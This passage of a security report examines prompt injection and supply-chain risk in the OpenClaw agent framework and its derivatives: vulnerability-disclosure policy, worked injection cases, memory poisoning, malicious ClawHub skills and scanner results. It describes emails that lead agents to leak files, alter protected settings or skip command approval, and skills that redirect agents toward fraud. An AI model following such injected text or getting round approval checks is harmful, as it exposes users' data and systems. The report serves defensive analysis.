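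*INFUSE* (2026) found no detectable difference in attack success rates between two scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. It replayed 90 attacks that had worked on a simple coding agent, using the same model, GPT-4o mini. About 22% worked in Claude Code and 18% in Codex CLI, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Around four-fifths of the attacks stopped working when the scaffold changed, although some might have failed on a second attempt in the original agent too.

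Developers can also add protection without changing the model. *ClawGuard* (2026) describes a security layer that made attacks through skills and MCP tools less successful with every model tested, and nearly eliminated successful attacks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Refusals increased about sixteenfold on average, which the researchers interpret as better detection of attacks. A vendor would also need to know how often the layer blocks legitimate work.

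Together, these experiments are strong evidence against treating prompt injection as purely a vulnerability of the model. But like the KimiClaw comparison, they don't identify which design choices make the difference.

### From a blanket exclusion to a boundary rule

The line history of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026) dates the section on reports the project will not accept to 30 January 2026. An early version of the policy, preserved on mirror sites, excluded only three kinds of report: those about installations exposed to the public internet, those about uses that the documentation advises against, and those about "Prompt injection attacks", with no exceptions.

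The policy in OpenClaw's release 2026.2.22 kept that wording. By 24 February, the policy contradicted itself. One list still excluded every prompt injection attack, while a new list of common false positives excluded only those "without a boundary bypass".

OpenClaw's *Security Policy* now uses the narrower exclusion, rejecting reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a policy, authentication or sandbox boundary. It states that the model is "not a trusted principal", meaning that the rest of the software should not rely on the model to behave well. The project's *Security trust model* repeats the rule and lists reports that show only prompt injection among those the developers close without action.

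In practice, the developers had already accepted some reports connected with prompt injection. They published the advisory about folder names on 18 February, while the blanket exclusion was in force. Another advisory, GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm, concerned a flaw that let outsiders write arbitrary text into OpenClaw's logs. According to GitLab's advisory database, a model that later read the logs could treat this text as an instruction. In both cases OpenClaw had mishandled text before it reached a model, so the developers had a specific fault to repair.

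### Applying the rule to three attacks

Suppose an agent follows instructions in the accountant's email and sends last month's invoices to a stranger. OpenClaw would not publish an advisory, because the owner has allowed the agent to read files and send email, and the agent has done nothing its settings forbid. OpenClaw also would not publish one if the email made the agent delete those files in a default installation, which has no sandbox and doesn't ask for approval.

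An email that persuades the agent to change its own protected settings is a different case, because OpenClaw has a guard against such changes. The fix for an earlier advisory, in version 2026.4.20, extended the guard's list of forbidden changes but left it incomplete. Version 2026.4.23 replaced that list with a short list of permitted changes and blocked everything else. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) rates the flaw that remained after the first fix as high severity. The attack needs a tool that only the owner's agent can use, but the developers still counted the flaw as a vulnerability because the guard marks the boundary between the model and the owner.

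An attack that makes the agent run a command without the required approval would also get an advisory, since the policy lists command approvals among its security boundaries. GHSA-3hcm-ggvf-rch5, the allowlist flaw described earlier, is one such bypass. The rule covers only failures of the check itself. If an email tricks the owner into approving a harmful command, the check has worked as designed, and OpenClaw would probably close the report.

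| What the injected text achieves | Boundary crossed | Advisory? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misuses a permission it already has | None | No |
| The agent changes its own protected settings | The guard on settings | Yes |
| The agent runs a command without the required approval | Command approval | Yes |

Whether a prompt injection counts as a vulnerability under this rule depends on which protections are on. In April 2026, OpenClaw stopped asking for approval by default. In installations using that default, an injected command that would previously have needed a flaw in the approval check no longer needed one. Looser defaults can therefore reduce the number of reports that qualify as vulnerabilities while making users less safe.

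Memory is the weakest part of the policy. OpenClaw treats memory files as trusted, on the grounds that anyone who can edit them has already crossed the owner's trust boundary. But the agent edits these files too. In tests by Li and colleagues, outside text reached OpenClaw's main memory file in 53% to 73% of the relevant cases, depending on the model. The attackers had no access to the files and relied on the agent to write to them. A report of such an attack would probably not meet OpenClaw's criteria for a vulnerability, even though the attack causes untrusted text to be treated as trusted.

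### Arguments for and against the exclusion

The best argument for the exclusion is that an advisory should list a version that fixes the problem, and no version of OpenClaw can guarantee that a model will ignore every malicious email. *BrowseSafe++* supports this, because attackers who revised their text eventually succeeded against all seven agents on many tasks. An advisory with no fixed version would stay open indefinitely, and users might stop paying attention to other advisories.

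If each successful wording counted as a separate vulnerability, the developers would also receive more reports than they could manage. The public competition produced more than 1,600 successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The developers already complain in their policy about the volume of findings from AI scanners, and say the project has no money to pay for reports.

The rule also encourages sound design. OpenClaw's developers tell owners to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model and to limit the damage with permissions and sandboxes. A report that identifies a broken boundary gives the developers something to fix and test.

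One argument against the exclusion is that users can be harmed just as seriously when no boundary fails. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes a user who asks an agent to research a topic and write social media posts about it. A malicious web page could make the agent read the user's secrets and publish them. The agent may be permitted to search the web, read files and post, in which case OpenClaw's rule would not count this as a vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, but the example is realistic for this kind of assistant.

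Like OpenClaw's default settings, the policy also assumes an expert owner, while commercial products attract people who don't want to manage an agent's tools and sandbox. Wang, Gao and colleagues describe QClaw as emphasising "zero-threshold usability" and MaxClaw as ready in ten seconds and requiring no technical knowledge. Customers of these products may never see the settings the policy relies on.

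No patch can stop every injection, but ZeroClaw's results suggest that a scaffold can stop many of them, so the claim that nothing can be fixed is also too broad. OpenClaw does try to limit injection, for instance by marking outside text, but someone who finds a way to weaken that protection may have no boundary bypass to report.

On balance, the rule is reasonable for an upstream project that can't know how people will use its code, but much less so for a finished product. The vendor of an email assistant knows that strangers will send the assistant messages and chooses what it may do with them. If one email can make the assistant leak a customer's files under the settings the vendor supplied, the vendor can change those settings, and customers have good reason to expect a notice even if OpenClaw itself has no flaw.

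### How other vendors classify such reports

Microsoft has treated some prompt injection attacks on its own products as vulnerabilities. In June 2025 it assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a critical flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider's email make the assistant disclose data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. In August 2025 it fixed CVE-2025-53773, which let injected text make GitHub Copilot change its own settings and then run commands without approval.

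OpenClaw's rule would probably cover the GitHub Copilot flaw, which closely resembles the one in OpenClaw's own settings guard. It's less clear whether the rule would cover the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw. Microsoft classified that flaw as information disclosure, which describes the harm to the customer, whereas OpenClaw's developers would first ask which boundary had failed. Two cases don't establish how Microsoft would treat every prompt injection report, particularly one about an agent that misuses a permission the user gave it.

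Eykholt and colleagues tested a proprietary assistant that repairs code after a user tags a problem report on GitHub. Its developers took a view closer to OpenClaw's early policy, arguing that by tagging a report, users consented to "any and all actions performed by the agent". Users can't meaningfully consent to the hidden instructions that the researchers placed in such reports, so their argument is a poor reason to dismiss a security finding.

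The *Security Policy* for ClawSec, a set of security add-ons for agents, is more open than any of these. It invites reports of "prompt injection vectors" and doesn't appear to require a boundary bypass. That suits a product meant to block such attacks, because its developers can use each new method to improve it.

The same attack could therefore receive a CVE number in one company's assistant and no public record in another's. Scout combines OpenClaw technology with Microsoft's own controls. Microsoft chose Scout's permissions and connected it to customers' data, so it could still have a vulnerability to fix even if OpenClaw correctly closed a report about Scout as permitted behaviour.

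## Skills and plugins from public marketplaces

A vendor also decides where its assistant gets its skills. OpenClaw owners can install them from ClawHub, the project's public marketplace, where researchers found hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. These skills were not part of OpenClaw's code, so a product built on OpenClaw doesn't contain them automatically. A bad skill can get into a product if the vendor includes it or if customers can install skills themselves. A vendor that includes a skill inherits that skill's flaws as well as OpenClaw's.

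### What a skill contains and what it can reach

OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* describes a skill as a bundle of text centred on one file, SKILL.md. This file tells the agent in ordinary language when and how to use the skill. Some skills also have scripts, a setup program or a list of other software they need. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, found program code in 44.3% of the 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026, while the rest were pure text.

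An OpenClaw user installs a skill with a single command. The agent can then choose the skill whenever it seems to suit a request. It reads the skill's instructions, fills in a command with details from the request or material such as an email, and runs it. The command normally has the same privileges as the user, so a skill that needs only a city and a date could also read the user's documents and saved passwords, unless a sandbox prevents it. The model then receives whatever the skill prints.

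A developer using an ordinary software library writes each call and can check what data goes into it, but when an agent uses a skill, the model decides which calls to make and what data to pass as it works. The skill's author can influence these decisions even if the skill contains no code, because its instructions steer the agent. According to *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, this helps attackers disguise their actions. Malicious libraries usually run when someone installs or loads them, whereas a malicious skill runs in the middle of a task, where reading a password can pass for signing in to a service. Two skills in the collection told the agent that it was an autonomous being that "expands, adapts, and evolves", and a script rewrote the agent's instructions to match.

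OpenClaw advises owners to treat other people's skills as untrusted code and read them before enabling them. This is sensible advice, but a customer who bought an assistant because it required no technical knowledge is unlikely to follow it.

Other agents have the same problem. Anthropic's Claude Code accepts plug-ins from outside developers, and Kapner (2026) warns in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* that each plug-in gets full access to the user's terminal, files and environment variables. The marketplace has no central vetting, no code signing and no sandbox for plug-ins while they run.

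### Plugins as trusted code

An OpenClaw plugin is more deeply embedded than a skill. It runs inside the Gateway, and OpenClaw treats it as trusted code. The project stated this position in a March 2026 advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026).

A plugin can therefore do whatever the Gateway can, including running commands and reading the keys the Gateway uses. OpenClaw's optional sandbox offers little protection because it confines the agent's commands, and the plugin runs outside it. OpenClaw's boundary rule for prompt injection also applies to plugins, so a valid vulnerability report has to show that the plugin crossed a boundary, for instance by loading without permission. Under this rule, a plugin that steals passwords is malware but not a vulnerability in OpenClaw, so a customer who reads only OpenClaw's advisories may never hear about it.

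The rule makes sense when the owner chose the plugin, much as people don't blame Windows for a harmful program they installed themselves. It is less satisfactory when the vendor chose it. KimiClaw's customers, for example, depend on a Moonshot plugin that can open terminal sessions and move files, and many may not know it is there.

The advisories don't cover skills either. OpenClaw asks people who find a flaw in a third-party skill to report it to the skill's publisher, and to use ClawHub's own advisories only for flaws in the marketplace. ClawHub had more than 17,000 authors in March 2026, so a vendor has no single place to look up the known flaws in the skills it offers.

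### The ClawHavoc campaign

Many accounts of ClawHub mix malicious skills, which are written to do harm, with vulnerable skills, which contain an honest mistake that does damage only if somebody exploits it. This is one reason the reported size of the ClawHavoc campaign varies so much.

Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026 and disclosed the campaign on 1 February, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Anyone with a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old could publish a skill, and ClawHub did not verify publishers' identities. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated the download counts. *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks* (Ristig and Hill, 2026) reports that many posed as productivity, cryptocurrency or coding tools, and that several were among ClawHub's most downloaded packages.

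Of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills in *MalSkillBench*, 607 falsely claimed to require another program, which was malware that collected browser passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. These skills didn't need a clever attack on the model.

The published counts range from 76 to 1,467, and they measure different things.

| Count | Source of the count | What it includes | Skills examined |
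|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | Snyk, 5 February | Skills that staff confirmed by hand as malicious | 3,984 |
| 341 | Koi Security, 1 February | Malicious skills | 2,857 |
| 824 | Koi Security or Bitdefender, later | Malicious skills in a larger marketplace | More than 10,700 |
| 1,184 | Antiy, by 5 February | Malicious skills from twelve accounts | Not given |
| 1,467 | Snyk, 5 February | Skills with a security issue of any kind | 3,984 |

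The highest and most misleading number comes from *Technical Report* by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk. They scanned 3,984 skills for nine kinds of problem. Some of these, such as reading public web pages or having access to a bank account, are risky features that a legitimate skill may need. The scan found a critical issue in 534 skills. The researchers confirmed 76 as malicious but didn't have time to review everything the scanner had flagged, so the true number was probably higher. They also counted a skill again if an attacker had republished it under another name.

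*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a study of disagreements between ClawHub's scanners, credits the figure of 824 to Koi Security, but *ASTELD* (2026) credits it to Bitdefender. The count of 1,184 comes from the Chinese security company Antiy, which traced 677 of the skills to a single account.

The percentage of skills that are malicious is even easier to get wrong than the number. *SkillGate* (2026) describes the 1,184 malicious skills as roughly 20% of those on ClawHub, which implies a total of about 5,900 and matches neither of the totals that other researchers give. Koi Security's first audit, which found 12%, is a safer basis because the same team counted both the malicious skills and the total. The later count of 824 works out at less than 8%, so the share of malicious skills may have fallen while their number rose. None of these figures measures how many people installed malicious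 skills.

### What got past ClawHub's new checks

ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check published skills. It also added its own audit system, ClawScan, and blocked downloads of skills that the checks identified as malicious. It removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious.

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that it had not blocked. Two offered help with financial charts but installed software that steals passwords from Macs, using much the same method as ClawHavoc. Both appeared on 17 May, more than three months after the first disclosures, and one had passed ClawHub's checks.

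The third skill hid its malware in a file so large that scanners might skip it. Another security company, JFrog, had publicly described this skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub therefore had trouble acting on known cases as well as detecting new ones.

The last two skills were designed to profit from the agent's cooperation. One posed as a financial adviser but took its recommendations from a list on the publisher's website, and the publisher earned a commission on them. The publisher could change the list at any time, so even a careful inspection of the skill before installation would not have shown what it would later recommend. The other recruited agents into a scheme to inflate the price of a cryptocurrency token. Antivirus software is poorly suited to finding either skill, because the harm comes from what the agent does when it follows the instructions.

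ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them, and on 1 June it announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. By September, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the audit page combined results from VirusTotal, ClawScan, SkillSpector and A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent. OpenClaw says its audits "are not a guarantee". A.I.G could not inspect compiled Python files (CVE-2026-84809), so ClawHub is rejecting skills that contain them until Tencent supplies a fix.

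### Flaws left by honest authors

Malicious skills attracted most of the attention in early 2026, but Li, Guo and colleagues studied mistakes. They ran automatic scanners over a March 2026 snapshot of all 48,682 skills on ClawHub. Two of the researchers then reviewed the results, and one of them labelled all 3,428 cases from the four main detectors by hand. The team also tried to exploit 40 of the flagged cases in a sandbox and tested 200 other flagged skills with a live agent.

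| Type of flaw | Skills flagged by the scanners | Skills confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A known flaw in other software the skill uses, where the agent's input can reach it | 1,555 | 47 |
| A flaw in the skill's own code that lets input run as a command or program | 848 | 315 |
| A password or key that the skill prints where the model can read it | 433 | 22 |

Three skills had two of these flaws, so the confirmed total is 381 skills, or 0.8% of the marketplace. This is a minimum because the search for flaws in the skills' own code covered only Python and JavaScript and missed some cases. These skills had about 529,000 downloads in total, although automatic copying by mirror sites inflates that number.

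The statistic in the first row of the table can mislead. Among the 3,128 skills whose software requirements the scanner could work out, 49.6% depended on a version with a known vulnerability. But most skills list no such requirements, so the affected skills made up only 3.2% of ClawHub. In most of these, the skill never used the flawed software when it ran, or the agent's input could not reach the flaw. Reachability mattered as much here as it did for LangChain's flaws in commercial products. In the sandbox, the researchers could exploit none of the 14 flaws they tried in required software, but they could exploit 21 of the 22 they tried in the skills' own code.

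Of the 1,555 skills with an outdated component, 78.3% had at least one component with a flaw that was already public when the author released the skill. The typical flaw had been public for nearly two years, and a fixed version almost always existed. Six months later, authors had removed or updated the flawed component in only 1.7% of cases, even though more than half of these skills had received some update. A vendor that includes such a skill in its product cannot count on the author to keep it safe.

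In the test with the live agent, the researchers planted instructions in outside material, and the agent ran the attacker's command with 97 of the 200 skills. The finding that matters most for scaffolds is that in 95 of those 97 cases, the agent had copied the attacker's text into its own command line, and the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, acted on it before the skill started. In 56 of the 97 cases, the skill had no confirmed flaw. When the researchers replaced the shell with a tool that starts programs directly, the attack worked with only 10 of the 97 skills.

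That fault lies in how the scaffold runs commands, so a vendor that inherits such a tool is exposed even if every skill in its store is sound. The exact rates call for caution because the researchers used their own test software and GPT-4o mini, a small and old model. In a few further trials, the larger GPT-4o refused values that were recognisably code but accepted ones that looked like ordinary details, such as a date. The remedy doesn't depend on the model, and a vendor can apply it without changing any skills.

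Wang, Ba and colleagues cite another widely quoted figure, from a Cisco report, that 26% of about 31,000 public skills had at least one vulnerability. The gap between this and 0.8% probably reflects what each team counted as a vulnerability more than any difference between marketplaces.

### The test of MCP registries

Besides skills, assistants that support MCP can add servers from public registries. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that nine of the 11 registries the company tested accepted its harmless package "with no review".

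This shows that being listed in most of those registries was no evidence that an MCP server was safe. It doesn't show whether anyone would have installed the package or how long it would have stayed up after a complaint. An assistant is exposed to this danger only if its users or the agent itself can add servers from an open registry.

OX Security recommends using only verified sources, such as GitHub's registry. But a registry's checks can fail. The MCP project's own registry requires publishers to prove that they own the container images they list, but before version 1.7.9 it sometimes accepted an image without completing the check (OSV's *CVE-2026-45781*). A publisher could then attach their own name to someone else's software.

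### Which assistants use these marketplaces

The ClawHub figures apply to an assistant only if skills from ClawHub can reach it. They clearly can reach OpenClaw, and it is fairly likely that they can reach one Tencent product. Microsoft doesn't mention a link to ClawHub in its documentation for Scout.

| Assistant | Source of skills | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | ClawHub, or the owner's own files | ClawHub's scanners, then the owner |
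| QClaw | Possibly SkillHub, Tencent's mirror of ClawHub | Unclear |
| Microsoft Scout | Skills supplied by Microsoft, or the user's own files | Microsoft for its own; the user for the rest |

Tencent launched SkillHub in early March 2026, about a month after the ClawHavoc disclosures. Steinberger complained that Tencent was copying ClawHub's skills without supporting the project, according to Caixin's *Tencent Denies Copying Claims by OpenClaw Creator* (2026). Tencent replied that SkillHub was a local mirror for users in China and credited ClawHub as its source. By Tencent's figures, SkillHub sent out about 180 gigabytes of skills in its first week and fetched only about 1 gigabyte from ClawHub (TechNode, 2026). Tencent put the number of downloads at around 870,000, according to KOCPC.

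Those figures mean nearly all of SkillHub's users received Tencent's stored copies. If ClawHub removes a malicious skill, these users aren't protected until Tencent removes its copy too. The dispute was about credit and server costs, and Tencent's figures don't show how quickly it removes malicious skills or whether it screens skills before copying them.

The connection with QClaw is weaker. Claw Times, a little-known website, says that SkillHub is part of QClaw and that its skills are available there. This is plausible because Tencent owns both, but it needs confirmation before anyone applies ClawHub's figures to QClaw's customers.

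Microsoft takes a different approach with Scout. It now confirms that the product "combines OpenClaw code" with Microsoft's own security controls, though this doesn't establish how much code the two share. It says that every package comes through a "curated, signed Microsoft supply chain". Scout has five built-in skills, for Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Loop and interactive web pages, and Microsoft mentions no way to browse or install from ClawHub.

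Users can still add skills that Microsoft has not validated by placing them in a folder, where Scout finds them automatically. Skills follow an open standard that many assistants share, and Discover AI Skills shows ClawHub's installer putting a skill into Claude Code's folder, so an employee could probably bring a ClawHub skill to Scout with little effort. According to Microsoft, one of Scout's folders also synchronises between a user's devices, which would copy a harmful skill to them too. Scout asks for approval before it installs packages, contacts the network or writes files from the command line. This gives the user a chance to stop a harmful skill, which a default OpenClaw installation would not provide.

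Customers of other products built on OpenClaw have to find out whether the vendor kept the connection to ClawHub, removed it, or switched it to another store.

### How well scanning, signing and curation work

Published tests of scanners disagree. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that Snyk's detectors for critical issues caught 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 100 popular ones. But the team had found those malicious skills by checking what the detectors flagged, so the test could reveal little about what the detectors missed. In *MalSkillBench*, 93.2% of a Snyk scanner's alarms were correct, but it caught only 28.7% of the malicious skills and missed 2,814. At most 703 of the missed skills came from ClawHub, so real attacks may be easier or harder to spot than this result suggests. Even so, a vendor should take an alarm from such a scanner seriously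 and treat a clean result as weak evidence that a skill is safe.

Scanners have the opposite weakness with honest mistakes and raise too many alarms. Only 37.1% of the skills that Li, Guo and colleagues flagged for flaws in the skills' own code turned out to have one. The researchers tried checking the alarms with a language model. Given a few lines of code, it kept 90.5% of the real flaws, but 40% of the cases it accepted were false. Given more code, it was right slightly more often but missed over a third of the flaws. The researchers therefore checked everything by hand, which took about two months of full-time work. A company with twenty approved skills could review them this way, but a marketplace that receives new skills every day could not.

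A signature shows who published a skill and that nobody has altered it since. If ClawHub had tied signatures to verified identities, the twelve accounts that Antiy identified would have been harder to create and easier to trace. But a signature would not expose honest authors' mistakes or cover the list that the false financial adviser fetched from its publisher's website. According to getcommit.dev's *MCP's Security Crisis Is Architectural, Not Accidental*, OX Security asked Anthropic to introduce signed security statements for MCP marketplaces, and Anthropic declined. Nobody appears to have measured how many malicious skills signing would keep out.

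Snyk found critical issues in 13.4% of all skills on ClawHub but in none of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, a rival marketplace. The researchers acknowledge that this compares one marketplace's most used skills with another's entire contents, so it is limited evidence for curation. Popularity is also a poor substitute for review, because the ClawHavoc attackers inflated their download counts and the ClawHub skills with confirmed flaws were slightly more popular than comparable skills without them.

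A vendor can avoid most of these problems by reviewing a small set of skills, pinning their versions and reviewing each update, but it then offers far fewer abilities than an open marketplace. The reviews still have to be careful, since the email skill in which 360 found a path traversal flaw came from the assistant's own vendor.

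## Published advisories and how flaws are disclosed

OpenClaw had published 602 advisories by 15 May 2026. Hundreds cover OpenClaw itself, and few cover third-party skills. The advisories are the best public guide to which flaws a product built on OpenClaw may have inherited, but their number is a poor measure of how safe OpenClaw is.

### Where researchers found the flaws

In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) classified the advisories along two axes. They began with 190 advisories in February 2026 and extended the study to the 470 published by 15 April.

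The first axis is the part of the system an attacker would use, and the second is the stage of the attack. The stages run from getting hostile material into the system to causing damage, and five of the six come from MITRE ATT&CK. The researchers added the sixth, "context manipulation", in which an attacker changes what the model reads so that the model requests a harmful action. Permission rules may not stop this, because the request looks like any other tool call.

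Grouping flaws by both component and attack stage shows where a defence would help. Flaws in messaging connections matter in the first two stages, when hostile material enters the system and reaches the model, while flaws in the container sandbox matter in the last two, when an attacker tries to gain more access and do damage. A vendor with a good sandbox may therefore still have to worry about who can message its assistant.

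| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories in the February study | Advisories by 15 April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to the Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging connections | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Checks on commands | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools, including files and browser | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container sandbox | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
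| The computer's operating system | 0 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Connection to the model's provider | 0 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Messages between agents | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **190** | **470** | **100%** |

The Gateway and the messaging connections account for just over half of the advisories. The Gateway also had the most serious ones, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. The low figure for text the model reads partly reflects OpenClaw's policy of closing most prompt injection reports, so it doesn't show that such attacks are rare.

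Suwansathit and colleagues trace most of the flaws to the lack of a shared check on whom and what to trust. Each part of OpenClaw applies its own rules instead. Thirteen of the February advisories, for example, concerned allowlists that identified people by names they could change. On Nextcloud Talk, a stranger could pass for an approved user by taking that user's name. OpenClaw had separate code for each of 15 messaging services, and the same mistake appeared in the code for many of them.

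The fix was to accept only permanent account identifiers. OpenClaw had an automated test confirming that approval by username worked on Telegram, and the developers rewrote it to confirm that OpenClaw refuses users approved that way. The researchers argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws. A vendor that adds its own messaging service, as Tencent did with WeChat and QQ, has to decide again which identifiers to accept.

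The sandbox had a similar problem. OpenClaw passed container settings to Docker without checking whether they were safe, so the isolation depended on Docker's defaults. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six.

Separate trust decisions also make severity scores less informative. The researchers found three flaws, none rated critical, that together could give an attacker control of the computer. A vendor that fixes only critical flaws could leave all three in place.

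The detailed analysis of causes relies mainly on the February advisories. It covers 35 advisories about messaging connections, although the total had reached 119 by April. Some later evidence supports the diagnosis. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked* (2026), a hostile but detailed blog post, sorts 119 advisories and catalogue records dated up to early May and puts 88 of them in two groups that mostly concern who sent a request and what that person may do. Many of the April flaws were in newly added connections, whose developers had again written their own checks.

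### Matching advisories to code

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, examined whether automatic scanners could have found OpenClaw's flaws. They collected all 602 advisories published between 31 January and 15 May 2026 and looked for the code as it was before each fix. They excluded 130 advisories because they could not identify the change that fixed the flaw, and another 26 because the affected files contained no JavaScript or TypeScript for the scanners to read, which left 446 advisories.

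The 130 missing fixes are more than a fifth of the total. A vendor that installs complete OpenClaw releases receives those fixes anyway, but one that maintains its own altered copy needs to know which lines changed. Even researchers who searched systematically often could not identify them.

Of the 446 flaws, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. The most common type was incorrect authorisation (77), followed by path traversal (31) and command injection (30).

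The researchers tested two widely used scanners, Semgrep Pro and CodeQL, on the 217 flaws published from 1 April onwards. Semgrep detected 21.7% of them and CodeQL 13.8%; together they detected 31.3%. New rules that the researchers wrote based on the earlier flaws raised the rates to 66.8% and 75.1%. These figures are generous, because the researchers counted any warning in a file that the fix had changed as a detection. When they checked 50 warnings from a current copy of OpenClaw, only 6 pointed to real flaws.

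OpenClaw's developers already use both scanners, so a vendor that runs them on its own copy and gets a clean result should still read the advisories.

### Advisories for other AI software

OpenClaw's flaws are mostly of familiar types, as are those in other software that uses language models. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examines 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. Nearly all of OpenClaw's advisories appeared after that period. The most common types of flaw were code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialisation (the type found in LangChain's core). The researchers found no new type of coding mistake specific to language models.

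They also labelled 100 advisories by hand, using a list of risks for AI applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Supply chain risks appeared in 44, excessive agency (giving a model too much power to act) in 20 and prompt injection in 18. More than a third of the advisories had several labels. In a typical combination, a malicious prompt influenced the model's output, which the software then used in a command without checking it.

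GitHub's advisory format has no field for how an attacker reaches a flaw. An advisory can list "command injection" without indicating whether the attacker needs an account or only has to send an email that the model will read. The vendor of an email assistant has to work that out, because it determines whether a stranger can reach the flaw in its product.

The lack of such a field also makes advisories about AI hard to count. Shifat and colleagues searched for words such as "llm" and "langchain", and 35 of the 295 results concerned software unrelated to language models. About a fifth of the entries had no fix when the researchers collected them, so a vendor can learn of a flaw from an advisory before an update is available.

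### How to interpret the number of advisories

Counts of OpenClaw's flaws vary with the date and what people count. OpenClaw had 73 published advisories in mid-February, when the co-founder of the security company AISLE checked who had reported each one (Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*). The tracking site Radical Notion has since listed 680 CVE records, some for related software such as ClawHub.

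| Date in 2026 | Count | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 73 | Published advisories | Fort |
| 15 April | 470 | Advisories | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| 30 April | 535 | Published advisories | OpenClaw |
| 6 May | 413 | CVE records | flyingpenguin |
| 15 May | 602 | Published advisories | Zhang and colleagues |
| Undated | 680 | CVE records, including related software | Radical Notion |

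The latest clearly dated count is 602. The undated count of 680 is probably more recent, but vuln.today, another undated tracker, lists only 526 CVEs. Some lists also count the same flaw twice. For example, Corgea's list of 100 OpenClaw vulnerabilities includes entries titled "Duplicate Advisory".

flyingpenguin divides 433 CVE records by the 164 days since OpenClaw's release, gets about 2.6 a day and asks whether any software has ever been this bad. The rate can't answer that question, because a high count may mean that software has more flaws, that more people are looking for them or that its developers accept more kinds of report.

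OpenClaw probably does have many flaws. It is young, it changes quickly and it connects to many outside services, each with its own checks.

But the project has also had an unusual number of people looking for flaws in it. AISLE's automated system found 15 of the first 73 flaws, or 21%, in about two weeks. Suwansathit and colleagues call those 73 advisories a coordinated audit, but Fort's list of credits shows many separate reporters. Steinberger wrote that every CVE against the project is "a career trophy". A less famous assistant with the same mistakes could have far fewer advisories simply because fewer people have examined it.

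Automation can also produce many advisories at once. OpenClaw published 39 on 17 April. 24 advisories credit the researcher zsxsoft together with an account called KeenSecurityLab. flyingpenguin dismisses that account as a placeholder and therefore suspects that one person with an automated tool was behind the batch. However, Keen Security Lab is a well-known Tencent research team. If the account belongs to that team, Tencent, which makes QClaw, was one of the main sources of reports about the code it uses.

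The definition of a flaw matters just as much. OpenClaw says it received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports that claimed a critical flaw, it rejected 95. Some rejected reports described only plugins running code, which they are meant to do. But the developers decide what is invalid, and some of the reports they rejected under their boundary rule may describe attacks that could harm users.

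Some published flaws could hardly affect a customer. CVE-2026-26323, which scores 8.6, is in a script that OpenClaw's maintainers use to update a list of contributors, and the installed program does not contain that script. The allowlist mistake did affect users, and this one kind of error led to 13 advisories. Grouping them together would shorten a project's list of advisories without reducing the number of flaws.

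The number of flaws rated critical depends on who scores them. Fort lists one of AISLE's findings as critical and nine as high. The CVE records, which use CVSS version 4, rate at least four of those nine as critical, according to the *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026). Fort's post also matches several advisory numbers to different flaws than the CVE records do, so a vendor should look up each number in the official record.

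Steinberger says the number of incoming reports has fallen as the software has improved. Published advisories also fell, from about 12 a day in late February to 5 a day between March and mid-April, then 4 or 5 a day until mid-May. Better code could explain this, but so could less searching for flaws or stricter screening of reports.

According to Radical Notion, none of OpenClaw's CVEs is in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. This is only mildly reassuring, because attacks on personal computers can easily go unreported, and the catalogue would not normally include malicious skills or prompt injections that have no CVE number.

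### The Trail of Bits audit

An audit by one experienced team avoids some of these problems. The security firm Trail of Bits examined OpenClaw in 2026 as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open-source projects. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own report, lists 24 confirmed flaws from the audit, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. There were 27 private advisories for these findings, so even here the number of advisories differs from the number of flaws.

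Trail of Bits used AI to search for flaws and had its experts review the results. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*, expert review matters because AI now finds possible flaws quickly, but the models tend to rate everything as critical without guidance. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, engineers in the programme review findings before sending them to a project's maintainers, which spares the maintainers many false alarms.

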